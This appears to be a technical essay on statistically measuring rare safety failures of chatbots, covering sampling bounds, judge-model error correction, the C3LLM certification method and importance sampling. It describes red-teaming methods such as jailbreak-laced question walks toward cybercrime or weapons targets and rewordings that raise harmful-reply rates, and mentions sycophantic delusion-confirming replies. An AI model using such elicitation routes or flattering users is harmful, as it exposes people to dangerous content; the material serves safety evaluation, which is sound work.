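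When some harms are severe, however, a mean that measures total damage is nearly as fragile as a tail statistic. Suppose the evaluator decides that the two worst conversations were a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary one, and scores them 1,000 instead of 9. The mean rises to 21.1, and the two conversations account for 95% of it. If the judge mistook one of them for harmless, the mean would drop to 11.1.

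Harms concentrated on one person may not be additive. A twentieth reply confirming someone's delusion could do more damage than the first, because by then the person may have stopped listening to anyone else. The remedy also differs. The developer of System D could find out what its ten harmed users have in common and protect them, whereas the users harmed in System C have nothing in common. For frequent, mild faults, such as slightly outdated advice on stretching, these differences matter little and the mean is the better summary.

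### What developers publish

Large developers mostly publish multi-turn safety figures as shares of acceptable responses or as comparisons with an earlier model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, mainly reports the share of replies in which a judge model finds no forbidden content. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI used conversations representative of challenging examples from real use, so the failure rate is a tail probability for difficult conversations. The rates from OpenAI's replays refer to ordinary traffic.

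OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including severe cases where the danger lies in the wider context. In a revision of the system card that month, OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Anthropic gives single-turn and multi-turn results separately in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. This is useful because a model can do worse on one without doing worse on the other. Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found it about as good as Mythos 5 over several turns. In a new multi-turn test about elections, Anthropic looked at borderline responses as well as failed ones, and Claude Opus 5 had fewer of them than Opus 4.8. Counting borderline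 responses keeps some information about near misses that a pass rate leaves out.

In December 2025, Anthropic published pass rates, with 95% confidence intervals, for multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.1 in 56%. The 86% could mean that every user in such a conversation faces a 14% risk of an inappropriate response, as in System C, or that 14% of the scenarios fail every time, as in System D. Results from repeated runs of each scenario would show which is closer to the truth.

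Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports that the model did 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the automated test of text safety. The card doesn't give a starting rate, so violations could have risen from 1% to about 2%, which would double them, or from 20% to about 21%, which would hardly matter. It also has no separate multi-turn figure or tail statistic. Reviewers at Google DeepMind read the flagged responses to look for dangerous ones and judged the losses "overwhelmingly" to be false alarms or not egregious, but the company doesn't say how many were exceptions.

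## Sampling error and judging error when failures are rare

A developer runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no failures. The failure probability p may be zero, but it may also be 1 in 10,000, since a test of this size would then usually come back clean too. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

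(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean conversations the bound is 0.3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

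A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test of 30,000 conversations with one failure can't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. A model therefore has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure.

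*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies these calculations to eight published safety test sets, all made up of single prompts or questions. The largest has 2,100 items, so a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 700. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the limit is 1 in 174.

Kaur argues that small tests are still informative about common failures. A test of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, and it barely helps distinguish between even lower rates. When failures are common, even a test with one failure can be reassuring. A 1% rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the 0.5% rate.

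Estimating a rate takes far more conversations than putting a limit on it. The expected number of failures is np, and for rare failures the count varies by about √(np), so

relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million conversations, and the 95% interval would still run from about 80 to 120 failures per million. Comparing two models also requires large samples. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 370,000 prompts per model.

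### Repeats of one profile

These sample sizes assume independent conversations. Two runs of the same profile share the user's circumstances and aims, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail. The second run therefore adds less information about users in general than a run with a new profile would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between profiles and not between repeats of one profile. With m repeats of each profile, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent conversations by a factor called the design effect:

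design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and applies it to texts written by the same person. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* gives a correlation of 0.75 for SIM-VAIL's three repeats. The design effect is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5, so the 810 conversations carry as much information as 324 independent ones. Confidence intervals should be about 1.6 (√2.5) times as wide as those calculated without accounting for the repeats.

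Running each profile more times would barely help. If conversations from the same profile have a correlation of ρ, any number of them carries at most as much information as 1/ρ independent conversations, or 1.33 when ρ is 0.75. At that correlation, running 30 profiles 1,000 times each would produce 30,000 conversations with about as much information as 40 independent ones.

The 0.75 applies to harm scores across nine models, though, and the correlation between failures of a single model could be quite different. For failures, ρ is the variance of the users' failure probabilities divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 for System C, where every user faces the same risk, and 1 for System D, where 1% of users experience a failure every time. The design effect matters only for conclusions about users outside the test, since repeats give a more precise failure rate for the 30 profiles.

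*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed scores to estimate how strongly results within a group vary together. This doesn't work for a clean test, because all the scores are the same and the standard error is zero. The evaluator then has to assume a correlation. The most cautious choice is ρ = 1, which means applying the rule of three to the number of profiles. For 30 profiles the bound is about 10%, even after 30,000 clean conversations. This caution is reasonable if the real population resembles System D's, because 30 random profiles would probably include none of the vulnerable 1%.

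Reports don't always make clear what the evaluator counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five replies to each. For four prompts (1.2%), at least one reply was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the share of all 1,640 replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. Kaur also warns that a tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. By the same reasoning, a hundred-turn conversation with a simulated user is one trial.

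### When most flags are wrong

So far every failure has been counted correctly. In practice a judge model makes mistakes, and with rare failures these can outnumber the failures themselves. Sensitivity is the share of failing conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and a true failure rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

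| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing conversations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of conversations, eleven times the true failure rate, and only 8% of its flags are correct. The flagged share also barely changes when the target model improves. Halving the true failure rate would lower the flagged share only from 1.09% to 1.04%, and eliminating failures would lower it only to 1%.

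Social media companies have the same problem when they estimate how much of what users see breaks their rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. They point out that if 0.1% of items actually break the rules, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items will be wrong in about half of its flags. Pinterest's team therefore concentrates on reducing false flags, as long as the judge still finds enough of the real violations. Experts who check the false flags usually find material that comes close to breaking a rule.

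In an audit of 600 randomly chosen sessions with Ash, the mental-health chatbot, the judge flagged all six that clinicians considered risky and wrongly flagged five of the other 594. Stamatis and colleagues put its specificity at 99.2%, yet only 6 of its 11 flags were right. If the same judge were looking for something present in 0.1% of sessions, only about one flag in ten would be right. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tests whether model judges can detect hidden manipulation, found that the share of correct flags had already fallen sharply at a prevalence of 5%.

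If the judge scores every reply separately, longer conversations are more likely to contain a false flag. With a specificity of 99% per reply, a harmless ten-reply conversation has a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. For a hundred replies, the chance is 63%. This especially affects any-turn failure rates, because one false flag makes the whole conversation count as a failure.

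Asking the same judge to rate a conversation again does little to reduce judging error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. This design effect arises because a judge that misreads a conversation once will usually misread it again.

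### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the true failure rate. The flagged share f is made up of correct and false flags:

f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

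p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. We recovered it only because we knew that the specificity was exactly 99%. If the evaluator believed it was 99.1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, more than twice the true rate, and at 98.9% it would be slightly negative.

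*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge is little better than guessing. Here the judge is good and the denominator is 0.89, but the estimate is still unreliable because the numerator subtracts a false-flag rate of 1% from a flagged share of 1.09%. A tiny error in either figure can exceed the difference of 0.09 percentage points.

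When the correction gives a negative result, evaluators usually replace it with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a model that compares peer reviews. In a safety report, readers could mistake that zero for evidence that the chatbot never fails, so it needs a confidence interval. The study calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers and redrawing the judge's error rates. A chatbot evaluator could resample whole profiles instead of papers and still redraw the error rates, which would account for both the repeats and the judge's errors.

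Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how uncertain the corrected rate is. Write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. If the judge has scored n conversations and people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ failing ones to measure its errors, then

variance of p ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

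Running the judge is cheap, so n can be very large and the first term nearly disappears. When p is 0.1%, the third term is tiny because p² is one in a million. Almost all the uncertainty then comes from the middle term, which reflects how precisely the judge's specificity is known. Human labels therefore reduce the uncertainty most when they go mainly to harmless conversations, about 330 for every failing one in this example.

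Even with 10,000 labelled harmless conversations and unlimited judging, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. If people read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and counted the failures, the standard error would be 0.03 points. This judge is worth using with the correction only if the failure rate is above about 1.4%, according to Lee and colleagues' formula. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and found that none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

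The PPI++ method starts from the failure rate in a random sample that people have labelled, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged more or fewer conversations in that sample than in the full set. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less useful, so a poor judge neither harms nor improves the estimate much. For the judge in our example, even judging an unlimited number of conversations would reduce the variance by only about 7%.

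Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the share of failures differs between the labelled conversations and the test, whereas PPI++ can then be biased. But the correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, which is doubtful for chatbots. A judge might wrongly flag many conversations about grief and hardly any about recipes. Measuring its specificity only on mental-health conversations would then make the correction subtract too many false flags from ordinary traffic. To avoid this, Dobi and colleagues measure the judge's errors on a random part of the same sample used to estimate the rate. This is safer when failures are rare, because a difference of 0.1 percentage points in specificity is enough to ruin the estimate.

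A developer may only need to know whether the failure rate exceeds a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this that adjusts the pass mark for the judge's estimated errors. The test doesn't require estimating the failure rate itself, but it still depends on how well people have measured the judge's errors.

### Reading the flags and some of the rest

Another approach is to use the judge only to decide which conversations people should read. In the example, reviewers would read all 1,089 flagged conversations and find the 90 failures among them. If the reviewers are right, false flags no longer affect the result. The number of failures the judge missed is still uncertain, so the reviewers also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate it.

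The 98,911 unflagged conversations include ten failures. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of the ten about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, the reviewers could then conclude only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged conversations fail, so they could have missed up to about 300 failures. Their estimate for the overall failure rate would range from 0.09% to 0.39%.

The reviewers would have read about 2,100 conversations. If they had picked the same number at random, they would probably have found about two failures, and the 95% interval would have been roughly 0.01% to 0.35%. Reading the flagged conversations first therefore gives a much higher lower limit and 90 real failures to learn from, but no better upper limit. To show that the judge had missed no more than ten failures, the reviewers would need to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures in them.

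*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used this kind of sampling on discussions between programmers. A language model labelled each discussion as toxic or not, and a second program flagged labels that were likely to be wrong. Reviewers checked 4,800 unflagged discussions that the model had labelled non-toxic and found four toxic ones, or 0.083% (95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%). The full set had 122,883 unflagged discussions, nearly all labelled non-toxic, so the model probably missed about 100 toxic ones but could have missed from about 30 to 260.

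The Ash researchers had three confirmed failures and two ways of allowing for missed ones. The judge had found all six risky sessions in the random sample, so its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%. Dividing three by 0.54 gives about 5.5 failures in 20,000 sessions, assuming that Ash fails no more often in risky sessions the judge misses than in those it catches. But a remark too indirect for the judge to recognise may also be too indirect for Ash, so Ash's failures may be concentrated in sessions that never reached a clinician. The random sample doesn't depend on this assumption, but its upper limit of 0.5% is consistent with as many as 100 failures in 20,000 sessions.

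Stamatis and colleagues also checked sessions just below the judge's usual threshold for review. The judge assessed every session four times, and a flag normally required at least three positive results. In the September data, 318 sessions had only one or two, and none was a failure. The rule of three puts the failure rate in this group below 0.94%. This is reassuring about borderline sessions, but it doesn't cover sessions with no positive results.

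### C3LLM

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, present a method called C3LLM that puts statistical limits on how often a chatbot gives dangerous information in a conversation. They call these limits certified because they hold, with 95% confidence, for a whole distribution of conversations and not just for those in the test. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick a harmful target, such as instructions for building a bomb. They took 68 targets from a benchmark called HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime.
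2. Language models write indirect questions around people or books connected with the target. For explosives, they might ask about Alfred Nobel's main contribution and then about the steps it involved. The researchers keep 100 questions per target.
3. Software links any two questions that are related in meaning but not nearly identical, which produces a network, or graph.
4. A random process picks five different questions from the graph, and the software puts them to the target model one after another.
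5. GPT-4o judges whether any of the replies revealed the target.

The researchers repeat the last two steps 50 times and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of failures. This is the exact interval for a proportion, and for zero failures it rests on the same calculation as the rule of three. They used four ways of picking the questions:

- *Random with jailbreaks:* the process draws all five questions at random, and each has a 20% chance of coming with a jailbreak, a text meant to get around the model's safety training.
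- *Path:* the process draws the last question at random and finds the earlier ones by walking backwards along the links, so that each question is related to the next.
- *Path to target:* this works like the ordinary path, but the last question has to be close in meaning to the harmful target.
- *Adaptive:* the walk starts at random. If the model answers, the next question is more likely to be closer to the target, and if it refuses, the next question is more likely to be further away.

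The table gives the lower and upper limits for the cybercrime targets, in per cent. Each is the median over the 40 targets:

| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Path | Path to target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
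| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the worst result. For a typical cybercrime target, about 85% of its 50 conversations with random questions and jailbreaks revealed the dangerous information, which puts the lower limit on its failure rate above 70%. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a failure rate is high, but too few to show that it is low. Nova Premier's best possible result, no failures in 50, is still consistent with a rate as high as 7.1%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure for every target and every way of picking questions.

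Wang and colleagues also compared their limits with the results of simpler tests. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 160 combinations of a cybercrime target and a way of picking questions. In 157 of them, the certified lower limit was at least five percentage points above the failure rate for the same questions asked one at a time. Part of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail instead of one. The lower limit was at least five points above the failure rate for fixed five-question conversations in only 22 of the 160 combinations, so most of the extra risk that C3LLM revealed would also have appeared in an ordinary multi-turn test.

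Each limit applies only to the method used to pick the questions. Jailbreaks made DeepSeek-R1 look much worse than ordinary paths did, while Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the test with jailbreaks and worst when the questions led towards the target. The limits also depend on the subject. On chemical and biological targets, Claude's limits were 0.1% to 10.6% for all four methods, and DeepSeek-R1's lower limit on ordinary paths fell from 47.2% to 22.1%. None of these figures is the probability that a real user gets dangerous information, because language models wrote the questions and the researchers decided how to combine them.

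More sampling from the same graph would narrow the intervals but would not make the estimates more representative of real use. Kaur compared the wording of prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench with 9,089 real user messages. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But those messages came from ordinary users, so the benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

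The limits also depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which Wang and colleagues don't report checking against human labels. The 72.1% is a lower limit on how often GPT-4o labels a conversation dangerous. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations and missed no dangerous ones, the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower this limit only to 69%. The same error rate would reduce Claude's lower limit in the first column from 2.8% to zero. Missed failures would matter more for Nova Premier, whose upper limit would rise from 7.1% to 14.2% if GPT-4o detected only half of the dangerous conversations.

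C3LLM accepts any distribution of conversations, so an evaluator could replace the graph of harmful questions with one based on real traffic. The limits would then better reflect actual use, but dangerous replies would be far rarer. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 50 conversations would contain no failures 99.5% of the time. In those cases the certified range would be 0% to 7.1%, the same as for a model that never fails.

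## Importance sampling: making failures common and correcting for it

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million randomly sampled conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Importance sampling can greatly reduce that number. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the target model that fails much more often, then reduces the weight of each failure in proportion to how much more likely the alteration made it.

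The method is easiest to follow with single replies to one fixed message. Write P(x) for the probability that the target model gives reply x, and A(x) for the probability that the altered model gives it. F(x) is 1 if the reply fails and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by A(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x) = Σ A(x) × [P(x) / A(x)] × F(x)

The last sum is an average over the altered model's replies. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). For n replies from the altered model, the estimate is

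estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ)

Suppose the target model fails in 1 reply in 10,000 and the altered model in 1 in 10. If the alteration makes every failing reply 1,000 times more likely, each failure gets a weight of 0.001. We would expect 50 failures in 500 replies from the altered model, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the true rate. The standard deviation of the number of failures is √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7, so the relative standard error is about 13%. Direct sampling would need about 556,000 replies for the same precision, and 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

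### A second route to failure

The example is favourable because all the failures have the same weight. Suppose instead that the target model can fail the man with the headlights in two ways, by writing a log of the signals or by advising him to follow one of the cars. Each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The altered model writes the log in 1 reply in 10 but advises following a car in only 1 in a million.

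A test of 500 replies would then miss the advice 99.95% of the time. The estimate would come out near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and the evaluator would still calculate a relative error of about 13%. In the one test in 2,000 that includes the advice, that reply has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.000001 = 100, which alone raises the estimate to 20%, a thousand times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many tests, but only because a few very large overestimates balance all the underestimates.

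Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. Let r be the altered model's failure rate. Let D measure how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failures, with 0 meaning that it raises them all by the same factor. Then

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

With only the log, D is 0 and the formula gives a relative error of 13%. With both the log and the advice, D is about 25,000 and the true relative error is about 2,200%. The evaluator can't detect this larger error from a typical test, because the sample lacks the replies that would reveal it.

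A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Yang and colleagues warn that a good effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the samples cover every route to failure. For example, fifty failures that each have a weight of 0.001 have an effective sample size of 50, the highest possible for fifty samples, even if the model can also fail in a way that none of them shows.

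One safeguard is to draw each reply from the original target model with, say, a 1 in 10 probability. Then no weight can exceed 10, so a single surprising reply distorts the estimate less. But a test of 500 replies would still miss the advice more than 99% of the time.

### Weights over a conversation

In a conversation, the weight compares the probabilities of the whole trajectory under the two models. With q for the simulated user, as before, it is

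w = ∏ [q(uₜ | z, hₜ₋₁) × P(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)] / [q(uₜ | z, hₜ₋₁) × A(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)]

= ∏ P(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / A(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The simulated user's terms cancel in the weights because, given the same history, it writes each message with the same probability whichever model wrote the replies. The evaluator doesn't need to know those probabilities. The result is still a failure rate with that simulated user, and the weights don't correct for differences between it and real users.

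If the evaluator also makes the user pushier, the terms no longer cancel, and the weight has to include the ratio of the message probabilities under the old and new instructions. In principle, this could convert a failure-seeking simulator's results into failure rates for a cooperative one. But a cooperative user would almost never write many of the pushy messages, so the conversations containing them would have weights close to zero and contribute little to the estimate.

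Even with an unchanged user, the weights become less even with every turn. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's ratio varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ratio would then typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. After T turns, the effective sample size as a share of the conversations is

effective share = exp(−T × 0.5²)

| Turns | Effective share of the sample |
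|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 0.005% |

At 20 turns, 10,000 conversations carry about as much information as 67 equally weighted ones, and the 1% with the largest weights account for nearly half of the total weight.

Importance sampling can still save work at 20 turns. Suppose again that the alteration raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, but that the failures' weights vary this much around their average of 0.001. Reaching a relative error of 13% would then take about 82,000 conversations with importance sampling, compared with 556,000 with direct sampling. For conversations of 28 turns or more, direct sampling would need fewer conversations than importance sampling.

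Keeping the standard deviation down to 0.5 per turn is also hard. Each reply's ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time. In a reply of 200 tokens, independent variations of just 3.5% per token would add up to a standard deviation of 0.5.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by using the altered model for only a few turns, because the ratio is 1 when the original model writes the reply. If the evaluator is measuring the share of conversations with a failure in any turn, they can also ignore the ratios for turns after the first failure, since later replies can't undo it. Using the altered model for only a few turns suits failures that depend on one bad reply. A spiral like Allan Brooks's built up over many replies that were each a little too agreeable, so making such spirals common would probably require altering many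 turns.

### Ten thousand replies to one request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on single replies. To see how much a test with one reply per request can miss, they first sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models and sampled 10,000 replies to each. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table compares the results with those for a single reply, generated by always choosing the most probable next token:

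| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with any harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with one reply per request, but not with 10,000.

Some of the increase may come from judging errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge can't have made errors that often on Olmo-3-7B's replies in general, or the model's figure would be well above 17.9%, but it may have made more errors on the other models' replies.

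Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single attempt with that exact input draws a harmful reply. They sampled from a version of each model that they had made more likely to fail, and weighted the results to correct for this change. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce similar estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

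The saving is convincing for the more common failures, but the evidence is weaker for failure rates near 1 in 10,000. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which at that rate would contain one failure on average. Seeing one failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so requests that rarely cause failures were included only if they happened to produce one.

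The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which are closer to what goes wrong in ordinary conversations. The researchers tested two models on 20 leading questions for each behaviour, such as whether the model agreed that traditional working hours were outdated. The saving was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The probability of a harmful reply can differ greatly between requests that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. When the researchers sampled 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the originals and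 61% of their worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording of the headlights man's message could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude for another man who words the same worry differently.

### Covering more of the routes

Training the altered model to fail more often can make it miss some routes to failure. Iterative Unalignment, a method proposed by Yang and colleagues, trains the model this way over several hundred rounds. If the model concentrates on the routes it finds early, it produces the others less and less, until they disappear from the samples that guide its training. The method therefore penalises departures from the original model and increases the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. In the researchers' experiments, too weak a penalty led to severe underestimates, and too strong a penalty left the failure too rare to measure.

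They tested the method on harmless events, mainly whether a particular token appears in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". For such events they could calculate accurate reference probabilities, even below 1 in 100 million. These probabilities are a much better check than 10,000 direct samples, but they give little evidence of how well the method would work for a harmful reply that a judge has to recognise.

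On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of repeated tests, for events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. For the more likely of these events, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Even including the computation for training the altered model, the method used about 950 times less computation than direct sampling.

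For more common events, the training may take more compute than it saves. One test event required the words "the", "was" and "people" to appear in that order, which had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needed 113 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but more than twice as much compute in total.

Events that could happen in more ways were harder to estimate. When "the", "was" and "connect" had to appear in that order, the method needed about 1,150 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten. When they could appear in any order, it needed about 4,100, even though that event was three times as common. The method also needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion parameters, as on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million. Conversations can go wrong in many more ways than three words can be ordered, and the chatbots people use are far larger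 than either model.

Yang and colleagues also show that a method that misses routes to a rare event can still score well on the usual measure of accuracy, relative squared error. This is (estimate / truth − 1)², so an underestimate scores at most 1, while an estimate a hundred times too high scores 9,801. For one event with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the method's estimates were mostly too low, yet this measure showed its largest improvement over direct sampling. They therefore measure error by the ratio between the estimate and the truth, so that a tenfold underestimate counts as much as a tenfold overestimate.

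Another way to deal with missed routes is to claim only a lower bound. In the headlights example, the model does fail in at least 1 reply in 10,000, but it would be wrong to conclude that it fails in about that many. Transluce took this approach earlier with its propensity bound, which Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion stated in ordinary language. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the work, explains that the bound is calculated using samples from a separate model.

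Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts to draw out a chosen behaviour, and tested them on open-weight models. When the behaviour is rare, an agent has almost no successes to learn from, but changes in the bound show whether its prompts are getting closer to producing it. A high lower bound can show that a model is dangerous with a given prompt, but the model may still be dangerous when the bound is low.

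### Who can calculate the weights

To weight a reply written by the altered model, the evaluator needs the target model's probability for every token in it. Developers can get these probabilities for their own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models, but an outside evaluator who can only exchange messages with a closed chatbot cannot. Angell and colleagues also need access to the model's internal parameters to make the altered version, though they suggest that future methods might need only the token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of a reply.

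If the model reasons before it answers, the weight has to account for the reasoning tokens, even if the judge reads only the answer. Long reasoning could therefore make the weights very uneven after a single turn.

None of these experiments measured failures over a whole conversation. Angell and colleagues used single replies to single messages, and Yang and colleagues used texts of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues give the formula for conversations with a simulated user but leave testing it to future work.

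### Shifting the inputs instead

An evaluator can also make dangerous inputs more common without changing the model. The weight is then the input's original probability divided by its probability in the test.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early study of this kind. Wu and Hilton fed random sequences of tokens to three very small models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They chose tokens for which this happened between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 times, based on about 4 billion random inputs per case. They then compared methods that could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than direct sampling.

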